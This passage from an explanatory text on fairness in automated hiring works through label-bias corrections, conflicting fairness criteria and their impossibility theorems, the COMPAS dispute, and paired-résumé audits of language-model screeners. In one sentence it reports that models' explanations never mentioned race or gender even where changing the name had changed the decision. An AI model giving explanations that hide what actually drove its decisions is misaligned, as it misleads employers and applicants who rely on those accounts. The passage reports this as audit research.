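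The study is good evidence that a fairness test can get the direction of a bias wrong if its labels are biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), which examines AI résumé screening, likewise concludes from the study that fairness assessments are only as reliable as their labels. The invented firm could not use the same repair, though, because twice as many of its applicants from A have strong résumés, which leaves it no comparable reason to expect equal ratings.

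### Weights for biased labels

Reweighting can also address bias in the labels. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels meet a fairness criterion the analyst chooses, such as equal base rates. They also assume that whoever recorded the labels was trying to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their amount of bias allows. They define closeness using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

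For equal base rates, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplied every person's odds of a good label by the same factor within each group, just as selection by outcome does, so weights can reverse it. In a group with coefficient λ, a record labelled good gets the weight e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and any other record gets 1 / (1 + e^λ), which multiplies the odds by e^λ. To find λ, the analyst follows these steps:

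1. Set λ to 0 for every group and train the model.
2. Compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
3. Raise λ for groups below the overall rate and lower it for groups above it.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain, and repeat.

Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right coefficients, a sufficiently flexible model gets close to the true labels as the data grow. They tested their method on pictures of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training pictures to "2". A model trained on the corrupted labels classified 88.2% of test pictures correctly. Their weights raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels. However, they gave the method the share of digits that should be 2s (10%), and an employer doesn't know the corresponding figure for its workers.

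The five benchmark data sets, which include credit and criminal-justice records, had no true labels to check against. The weights usually reduced unfairness more than the alternatives did, but this cannot show whether they recovered the truth. Zhang and colleagues doubt whether the assumptions are enough to determine the true labels uniquely.

If the invented firm assumed equal base rates, the method would multiply the odds by about 1.57 for B and divide them by 1.57 for A. Both base rates would be 42.7%, and a model that can use group would give these scores for strong résumés:

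| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Nachum's weights | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| True chance if the ratings are right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True chance if managers missed one in ten good workers from B | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In both cases, the scores are wrong because the assumption of equal base rates is wrong. The second case also breaks the assumption about odds. Missing one in ten good workers halves the odds for strong résumés, from 8 to 4, but reduces them by only an eighth for weak ones. Weights that depend only on group and label multiply the odds for both kinds of résumé by the same factor, so they cannot exactly undo this error.

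### Recovering the right decisions from biased ratings

An employer may not need correct scores if it makes the right decisions. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that a fairness constraint called *equal opportunity* can sometimes recover the most accurate decision rule even when the labels are badly wrong. It requires a model to select the same share of qualified people in each group.

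In a modified version of the example, B also has 500 strong and 500 weak résumés, but managers miss half of B's good workers. They therefore rate only 40% of B's strong applicants as good, so a model with a cut-off of 0.5 rejects everyone from B. The table compares three rules. An error means interviewing someone who is not good or passing over someone who is.

| Rule | Errors by recorded ratings | True errors | Good workers found (A, B) |
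|---|---|---|---|
| Interview strong applicants from A only | 450 | 700 | 80%, 0% |
| Interview strong applicants from both groups | 550 | 400 | 80%, 80% |
| Interview nobody | 750 | 1,000 | 0%, 0% |

The first rule has the fewest recorded errors but violates equal opportunity. The second has the fewest recorded errors of any rule that satisfies equal opportunity, and is also the most accurate in reality. The constraint works because managers missed good workers with strong résumés at the same rate as those with weak ones. The good workers they recognised are therefore a representative sample of all the good workers in B, and 80% have strong résumés in both the sample and the full group.

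The theorem needs several assumptions. The best rule must select the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in each, which means that the groups have equal base rates. The labels for A must be right, and every good person in B must have the same chance of a wrong label. The data must be unlimited, and if wrong labels are the only problem, they must also satisfy

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

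where r is B's share of the people, η is how often the best rule is wrong, and ν is the share of B's good workers with wrong labels. In the altered example, r is 0.5, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, so the left-hand side is 0.2 and the condition holds. If managers missed more than three-quarters of B's good workers, it would fail, and the constrained model would interview nobody. A smaller B makes recovery easier, because A's correct labels then count for more.

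Other corrections work in some of these situations but not all. Blum and Stangl also prove that if wrong labels are the only problem, it is enough to reweight B's good records until B's base rate matches A's. In the altered example, each of those records would count three times, so B's strong résumés would score 0.67 and its weak ones 0.25. Both scores fall on the right side of the cut-off, although neither is the true chance.

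Reweighting can fail if people are also missing from the data. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, a quarter of each group is good, but half of the good people in group B are mislabeled and two-thirds of the rest of the group are missing. The recorded base rate in B is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. An equal opportunity constraint can still recover the right rule in such cases.

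Also requiring equal error rates among people rated *not* good makes matters worse. In the altered example, the right rule selects 20% of those rated not good in A but 40% in B, because many of those in B are good workers with wrong ratings. Blum and Stangl also reject requiring equal selection rates. That requirement fails if people are missing from the data, but it works in the altered example, where wrong ratings do not change anyone's résumé and the right rule selects half of each group.

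*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) reaches the same recovery result, under the same conditions, by transforming a model's scores and adjusting the cut-offs. The original example does not meet these conditions because only a quarter of B has strong résumés. Interviewing every applicant with a strong résumé finds a larger share of A's good workers than of B's (80% against 57%), whether or not managers missed one in ten. An equal-opportunity constraint would therefore exclude this rule, even though it is the most accurate.

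### Better measurement and the meaning of "good"

All of these repairs depend on assumptions that the firm cannot check from its records, such as that base rates are equal or that errors follow a particular pattern. The firm can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by measuring performance a second time.

The firm hired 175 people from B, and managers rated 80 of them not good. If the managers missed one in ten good workers, about 11 of those 80 are good, including 9 of the 20 with strong résumés. Assessors could look for these workers by reviewing work samples without names or earlier ratings. They should also reassess people from A and people with good ratings, since managers may have been too generous to some. The firm could then train on the new assessments, or at least estimate how often managers were wrong about each group.

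A second measure of performance is only possible for jobs that leave something to assess, and for people who are still at the firm or whose work it kept. It can also share the faults of the first. If managers gave people from B duller assignments, their work samples may look unimpressive even when assessors judge them fairly. Randomly assigning projects or sales territories would remove that problem for future hires, but it cannot correct the old records.

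Even when performance is measured accurately, the firm has to define good performance. Suppose some customers buy less from salespeople in group B because of prejudice. The sales figures are then accurate, and a model that predicts lower sales for group B is correct. Whether those salespeople are worse at the job depends on whether the firm defines performance as revenue or as selling skill. The firm could estimate the revenue lost to prejudice by randomly assigning customers to salespeople, but it would still have to choose between these definitions. Firms face similar choices about whether speed matters more than care and whether weekend availability is part of good performance.

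Zhang and colleagues define the deserved decision as one that accords with a person's "actions, efforts, or abilities", but the person who tries hardest may not be the most able. They require that deserved decisions not depend on group, but note that a coin toss would also meet this condition, so it cannot define what anyone deserves. An extension of their method allows group to affect what a person deserves, for employers that want to give a disadvantaged group extra support. The analyst has to enter the size of that effect before the calculation starts.

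## Measuring fairness between groups, and why the measures conflict

Suppose the invented firm has solved every problem so far. Its weighted records represent all 2,000 applicants, its managers rate people correctly, and everyone agrees on what "good" means. The model scores every strong résumé at 0.8 and every weak one at 0.2, which are the true chances that the applicant is good. Even then, the most common measures of fairness give conflicting answers about whether the firm's interview decisions treat the two groups fairly.

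### The main criteria

Let G be a person's group, S their score, and D the decision, which is 1 if the firm interviews them. As before, Y is 1 for people who would be good at the job.

- *Equal selection rates*: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The firm interviews the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates*: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0. The firm interviews the same share of the good workers in each group, and also the same share of the people who would not be good.
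- *Calibration within groups*: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success whichever group the person belongs to.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called equal error rates "equalized odds". They also proposed equal opportunity, the weaker criterion that Blum and Stangl used, which requires equal error rates only among good workers (y = 1).

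Calibration applies to scores, unlike the other criteria, which apply to decisions. Its closest equivalent for decisions is *predictive parity*, which requires that the people selected from each group succeed at the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that calibrated scores can violate predictive parity. If most interviewees from one group score 0.9 and most from the other score 0.6, their success rates will differ even though the scores are calibrated. The invented model has only two scores, so this problem doesn't arise.

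If the firm interviews all 750 applicants with strong résumés, the results are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants interviewed | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Good workers interviewed | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 350 (57%) |
| Other people interviewed | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 650 (8%) |
| Interviewees who are good | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |

The scores are calibrated and the rule satisfies predictive parity, but it fails the other criteria by a wide margin. A good worker from B is much less likely to get an interview than a good worker from A, because a larger share of B's good workers have weak résumés.

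### Three ways to fill 750 interviews

The firm could meet a different criterion by dividing its interviews differently. The table compares the best it can do under each rule.

| Rule | Interviews (A, B) | Good workers found | Share of good workers found (A, B) | Interviewees who are good (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 500, 250 | 600 | 80%, 57% | 80%, 80% |
| Equal selection rates | 375, 375 | 525 | 60%, 64% | 80%, 60% |
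| Equal opportunity | 395, 355 | 537 | 63%, 63% | 80%, 62% |

Under the last two rules, the firm interviews everyone from B with a strong résumé and some people from B with weak ones. For equal opportunity, let a be the number of people the firm interviews from A. It finds 0.8a good workers among them. In the other 750 − a interviews, it finds 200 good workers with strong résumés and 0.2 × (500 − a) with weak ones. The two groups have equal shares of their good workers interviewed when 0.8a / 500 = (300 − 0.2a) / 350, which gives a ≈ 395.

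The firm gets 63 fewer good workers under equal opportunity than under the highest-score rule, and 75 fewer under equal selection rates. Both fairness rules also lead the firm to turn away more than 100 strong applicants from group A and interview the same number of weak applicants from group B.

Under either rule, the scores stay the same and remain calibrated, but the firm uses a different cut-off for each group. Hardt and colleagues recommend this method because it works on any finished model without retraining. Because many people here have the same score, the firm would also have to draw lots among them.

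Equalising both error rates is harder. Under the equal-opportunity rule, the firm interviews 16% of the unsuitable people in A and 21% of those in B. To equalise these rates as well, it would have to interview about 23 weak applicants from A while turning away 116 strong ones from the same group. It would then find about 531 good workers.

### A short proof of the conflict

Chouldechova showed with one equation why a rule cannot meet all the criteria. It uses four quantities, each measured within a single group:

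- p is the base rate, the share of the group who are good.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of good people whom the rule selects.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the other people whom it selects.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people selected who are good.

The proof takes four steps:

1. A group of N people contains pN good people and (1 − p)N others.
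2. The rule selects TPR × pN of the good people and FPR × (1 − p)N of the others.
3. Among the people selected, a share PPV are good and 1 − PPV are not, so there are (1 − PPV) / PPV unsuitable people for each good one.
4. Dividing the second number in step 2 by the first must give the same ratio, so FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

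For the highest-score rule, the equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for A and 0.54 × 0.25 × 0.57 = 8% for B, as in the table.

Suppose the firm wants PPV and TPR to be the same in both groups. The last two factors are then equal, but the first is 1 for A and 0.54 for B. The false positive rate must therefore be almost twice as high in A as in B, so the error rates cannot all be equal. The main exception is when the base rates are equal. Another is a rule that never selects an unsuitable person, since its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

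Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

When base rates differ between groups, a rule can satisfy both statistical parity (equal selection rates) and equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates across groups) only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. Such a rule is no better than a lottery at picking good applicants. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. In one group 33% would repay on time, and in the other 10%. The bank meets both criteria by preselecting 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in each group,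 but it could do that by drawing names at random. Bargh and colleagues advise checking whether base rates differ before requiring equal selection rates.

Decisions can sometimes satisfy both equal selection rates and predictive parity. If the firm had only 500 interviews, it could give 250 to strong applicants from each group. It would then select 25% of each group, and 80% of the interviewees from each would be good workers. But it would interview only 40% of A's good workers, compared with 57% of B's.

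For scores, even this combination is impossible. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, every pair of criteria conflicts:

- A score with the same distribution in both groups and equal error rates at every cut-off carries no information about the outcome.
- A score with equal error rates at every cut-off that also means the same in both groups must predict perfectly.
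- No score can have the same distribution in both groups and also mean the same in both. The average of a calibrated score equals the base rate, so here it must be 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B.

These results apply to outcomes with two values. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) shows that with three or more values, equal selection rates and equal error rates can coexist under strict conditions. Suppose managers rated people poor, average or excellent, and the firm interviewed 10%, 50% and 90% of them respectively in both groups. If one group was 25% poor, 50% average and 25% excellent, and the other was 40%, 20% and 40%, the firm would interview half of each group. Real groups would balance this exactly only by coincidence.

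### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result without using cut-offs. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with the outcome being predicted have the same average score in each group, and people without that outcome also have the same average score in each group. A score can meet all three only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

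The proof is short. Let y be the average score of good people and x the average score of everyone else, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p.

For the invented firm, this gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for A and 0.65x + 0.35y = 0.35 for B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every good person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many other solutions.

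The firm's actual scores are calibrated but fail the other two conditions, because good workers average 0.68 in group A and 0.54 in group B, and the others average 0.32 in A and 0.25 in B.

The theorem also removes an exception that Chouldechova's equation allows for rules that never select an unsuitable person, unless the rule also finds every good worker. Calibration applies to the people a rule passes over as well as those it selects, so the people passed over must be equally likely to be good workers in each group. If the rule misses some good workers, this is impossible when the base rates differ and the rule finds the same share of good workers in both groups.

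Kleinberg and colleagues made no assumption about where the scores come from, so the theorem applies equally to a recruiter who rates applicants by hand. They did not recommend one condition over another.

### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of a controversy about criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. For a 2016 investigation, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. It counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

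| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but scored above 4 (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but scored 4 or below (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Scored above 4 and reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, answered that it satisfied predictive parity, which the last row roughly supports. Other critics of the investigation argued that calibration was the right test, and COMPAS passed that too. Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right about the figures, since a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates if the groups reoffend at different rates. Raising the cut-off, as some critics suggested, did not remove the gap in error rates.

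The equation also shows how much of the gap was unavoidable. The odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If PPV and TPR had been identical in both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72% against 52%).

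However, ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest, so these base rates could suffer from label bias. If police were quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the true base rates would be closer together and less of the gap in error rates would be unavoidable. The equation holds whether or not the labels are correct, so it can't be used to check them.

### The debate over fair tests in the 1960s and 1970s

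Psychologists had reached much the same point forty years earlier. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the debate to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether employment and college entrance tests discriminated.

In 1966, Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in employment as giving unequal chances of a job to people who are equally likely to succeed. Anne Cleary called a test biased against a group if a single prediction line, fitted to everyone, consistently predicted that group's results as too high or too low. The invented firm's highest-score rule is fair by both definitions, because strong applicants from each group are equally likely to succeed and all get interviews.

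Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that such a test could still be used unfairly. He wanted the number of people selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. The highest-score rule selects 500 people from A, where 500 would succeed, but only 250 from B, where 350 would. Thorndike's criterion would give about 441 of the 750 interviews to A and 309 to B. It would find about 565 good workers, fewer than the highest-score rule but more than equal opportunity.

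Also in 1971, Richard Darlington rewrote these definitions as correlations between group, test score and outcome. This made it possible to prove that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Darlington noted that Thorndike's definition was a compromise between two others but doubted it would settle anything, because "psychometricians are not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions" by compromise.

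In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed the fairness definition now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described another, predictive parity, without endorsing it. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal error rates in 1976. The research then largely stopped, and Cole wrote in 2001 that it had not produced any clear way to tell whether a test was fair.

Hutchinson and Mitchell think the work stalled because researchers had several competing definitions and little basis for choosing among them. Some researchers said at the time that the problem was not technical. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that "one's value system is deeply involved" in judging whether someone uses a test fairly, and Linn said that researchers should openly state the values built into their models.

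### Why importance weights cannot remove the conflict

Chouldechova's equation applies to any population and any rule for selecting people from it, regardless of how anyone trained the model or weighted its records. Importance weights help the firm estimate the equation's four quantities correctly, but if the true base rates differ between groups, correct estimates will still show the conflict between the fairness measures.

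Choosing a different target population could remove the conflict from the weighted records, but not from the actual applicant pool. Suppose the firm raised the weight of its strong hires from B from 2.5 to 5 and cut the weight of its weak ones from 10 to 6.67. The records would then represent a group B with 500 strong résumés and 500 weak ones, as in A. In those records, interviewing everyone with a strong résumé would meet every criterion. But only 250 people with strong résumés actually applied from B, so the firm would still interview 250 people from that group.

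Parity weights do even less, although they give both groups a base rate of 42.5%. They give the same weight to all the good workers in a group, so they cannot change the share of those workers whom a rule selects. In the weighted records, the highest-score rule still selects 80% of A's good workers and 57% of B's. The success rates among interviewees, once equal, become 75% for A and 85% for B. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the criteria, but don't guarantee that a given rule will.

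The conflict goes away if the groups' real base rates become equal. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study settings where people respond to how an institution will classify them, as when taxpayers decide whether to comply. In their method, the institution first equalises error rates, partly by making some decisions at random. It then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or benefit, until the same share of each group chooses to comply. Equal error rates and predictive parity then both hold.

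The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for people in different groups. Penn and Patty show that equal stakes are sometimes compatible with the other criteria, but not in general. Their model also assumes that people choose the outcome. That assumption fits tax compliance better than job performance, which depends partly on schooling that applicants can no longer change.

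### Settling for approximate fairness

Some researchers reply that the measures don't need to be exactly equal between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates and PPV that satisfy the equation for various base rates. They found many combinations when each measure could differ by up to five percentage points between groups and base rates were less than 20 points apart. There were more when base rates were close to 50% and when the people selected were more likely to succeed. Selecting fewer people also helps, because the people with the highest scores succeed most often.

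The invented firm fits this pattern. Suppose it interviewed only 645 applicants, of whom 375 were strong applicants from group A, 250 were strong applicants from group B, and 20 were weak applicants from group B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers interviewed | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Other people interviewed | 15.0% | 10.2% |
| Interviewees who are good | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| All applicants interviewed | 37.5% | 27.0% |

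The first three gaps are all under five points, although selection rates still differ by more than ten. The firm finds 504 good workers, only 12 fewer than if it had interviewed 645 strong applicants. If the firm uses all 750 interviews, no rule that does better than a lottery can keep the first three gaps within five points, and the tolerance would have to be almost six.

Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved that, under approximate fairness, prediction must come close to perfect or base rates close to equal as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. This doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues, since a five-point gap is not especially close to zero.

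Matsui Smola and Smola give a simple lower limit on the gaps for yes-or-no decisions. Add the gap in selection rates to the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. The total must be at least

|p_A − p_B| × |TPR − FPR|,

where TPR and FPR can come from either group. For the invented firm, a rule as informative as the highest-score rule is in A needs a total of at least 0.15 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 9 points. If the base rates were only 5 points apart, the limit would be 3 points.

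Bell and colleagues also looked for approximately fair selections in five real data sets. They required 30% of the people selected to be mistakes, to imitate an imperfect model, and varied the share of people selected. These are some of their results:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected for which a fair selection existed |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, women and men | 44%, 49% | Any |
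| Ukrainian maths test, rural and urban pupils | 40%, 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time in New York, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian language test, girls and boys | 4%, 11% | None |
| German test in Ukraine, rural and urban pupils | 27%, 9% | None |

These results show that the conflict is often mild, but they understate how hard it is to avoid. The search selected people using their true outcomes, but an employer does not know in advance who will succeed. A fair selection may exist even if no model can identify it from the applicants' résumés.

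Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust the output of an existing model to reduce the gaps in selection rates, error rates and predictive parity together. In their experiments, this improved fairness on the different measures at once with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real data sets to argue that the theorems often overstate the trade-offs people face in practice.

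Adjusting a model does not always reduce the gap between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested one common method, setting separate cut-offs for each group, on models for lending, criminal justice, education and other uses. The method reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than 5. In the five large-gap cases where the method had failed, it worked after Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs using data that the model had not been trained on. An employer whose gaps are already small might therefore do better to leave the model alone.

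A tolerance also has to be large enough to measure. The invented firm has 400 strong hires from A and 100 from B, so its estimate of the difference between their success rates has a margin of error of about 9 points. It could not tell whether the true gap was within five points. With far more records, it might detect a one-point gap that nobody minds. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes statistically detectable gaps from those that are unacceptable in practice, and proposes testing whether a gap exceeds a limit that someone must choose in advance.

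### Why a longer checklist cannot certify fairness

The main theorem in Matsui Smola and Smola's paper is that no finite checklist can certify a model as fair, so an employer cannot avoid choosing between criteria by checking as many as possible. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and still fail another. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

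In the simplest version, each criterion compares the groups' averages of some function of the features. For equal selection rates, the function is 1 for people whom the model selects and 0 for everyone else. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow, δ, in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and the groups satisfy it if δ is at right angles to it. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so δ can be at right angles to them all without being zero. The direction of δ itself is then a criterion that the groups fail. Matsui Smola and Smola extend the argument to error rates and calibration by comparing other distributions in the same way.

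The theorem uses a strict definition of fairness, which requires the two groups' data to have identical distributions. The invented firm's applicants fail this standard before the firm makes any decision, because 50% of A and 25% of B have strong résumés. The test that a model fails could also concern something trivial, such as how many applicants mention chess. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. They consider only two groups and two outcomes, and leave out definitions of fairness based on causes or on comparisons between individuals.

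A finite list of criteria can also be enough when the features take only a few values. The invented firm has two kinds of résumé, so comparing the groups' shares of strong ones would reveal any difference between the groups. Even with richer data, a few well-chosen criteria can capture most of the difference. In the COMPAS data, the difference left after applying the best two criteria was too small to measure.

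## Testing a screening model trained by someone else

Many employers buy a screening tool or instruct a general-purpose language model to assess applications instead of training their own model. A language model is trained on enormous collections of text rather than the firm's past hires, so the employer has no training records to reweight. The employer also can't safely rely on the vendor's assurances. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites 2020 research finding that vendors' claims about reducing bias often didn't match any technically defensible definition of fairness.

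### What the employer can still change

The employer still controls the model's input, the kind of answer requested, and how the answer is used. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared six kinds of answer, including a yes-or-no decision, a score from 0 to 100 and a choice between two résumés. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing qualifications, and ran them through four models. Scores reflected the differences in qualifications best. For one software job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but its yes-or-no answer was still "shortlist" every time.

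A score cut-off that suits one model may not suit another. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so an employer that changes models should reset it. When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one far more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer that uses comparisons should run each pair in both orders.

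Instructions not to discriminate are less dependable. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models such instructions along with real IT résumés under names that signalled race and gender. In a simple test, interview rates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, taken from Meta's careers page. With the same instructions against bias, one model's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants.

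Asking three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap between demographic groups, but the gap returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had changed the decision, so reading a model's explanations cannot replace testing its decisions.

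An employer that runs a downloadable model itself can also alter the model's internal calculations, which customers of commercial models usually can't do. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average internal activations for texts about different groups and treated the difference as a direction. While the model ran, they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

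### A paired-résumé test, step by step

Researchers have long tested employers by sending out matched résumés, as in the callback experiments described earlier. The same method works on a model:

1. Collect résumés suited to the jobs in question.
2. Make two copies of each that differ only in a signal of group, usually the name.
3. Run both copies through the screener exactly as the firm would use it, with the same job posting, instructions and cut-off.
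4. Count the pairs in which the two copies got different results.
5. Calculate the gap and its uncertainty.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used 24,024 pairs of short candidate profiles for 6,006 real American job postings to test models trained by others. One profile in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview.

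OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both profiles the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In b = 953 pairs only the white-named candidate got a yes, and in c = 443 only the Black-named one did. With n pairs in total, the gap is

(b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 mismatched pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks this by calculating

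(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation here. The standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n ≈ 0.155 points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.82 to 2.43 points. This formula treats the pairs as independent, but each posting supplied four of them. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap 2,000 times, each time drawing whole postings at random, and got the same interval.

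An employer with 1,000 pairs and the same share of mismatches would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. It could just detect a gap of this size but would probably miss one half as large. If the screener gives scores, the employer can average the differences within pairs and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs to get the standard error.

A tester who wants to know the effect of a name should change only the name between copies of a résumé. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, but also in descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Male versions got higher estimates. The researchers then tested the two kinds of signal separately on 300 of the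 résumés, using four models and two sets of instructions. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions, while the male name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four.

A third copy of the résumé with no name can show whether the model rates one group lower or the other higher. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, some models rated résumés with names lower than the nameless copy, and others rated them higher.

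Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so the employer should run each copy more than once. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had models summarise résumés under eight names signalling different races and genders, then had other models score the applicants. When one scoring model received only the sentence assessing the applicant's fit, no group did better on average, but for 14% of résumés the score varied by at least two points out of ten depending on the name.

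Much of this was general instability. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed how the sentence described someone, rerunning the request under the same name also produced a large change. An employer can rerun requests this way to find applications that a person should read.

### What the test can miss

A paired test measures whether a group signal changes the result. The criteria in the previous section instead compare how real groups of applicants fare. A model can pass the paired test and still select those groups at very different rates.

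Suppose the invented firm buys a screener that ignores names and, like the firm's own model, puts forward everyone with a strong résumé. Swapping names never changes the result, so the measured gap is zero, but the firm still interviews 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

A firm can also fail the paired test because of an adjustment it made for fairness. If it lowers the cut-off for B to equalise selection rates, some people with weak résumés will get an interview under a name from B but not under a name from A.

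Removing names from applications guarantees that a screener will pass a test that varies only the names, but it may change little else. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues to race and gender barely changed the differences in selection rates between groups. A simple statistical model could still predict both fairly accurately from the remaining text.

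*PopResume* (2026) proposes dividing the gap between groups into a part that comes from qualifications, such as education and work experience, and a part that comes from names and addresses. This reveals more than swapping names on resumes, but someone still has to decide which features count as legitimate qualifications.

An employer should also check that the model recognises better candidates, because a screener that picked people at random would show no consistent preference for any name either. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a test that any firm can run on its own postings. They write a résumé that meets exactly the stated requirements, then make better and worse versions by adding or removing one to three qualifications.

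When two candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% or 50%, mostly because it declined to choose. Across the nine models tested, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower on real résumés than on the artificial ones.

### Why audits of language models disagree

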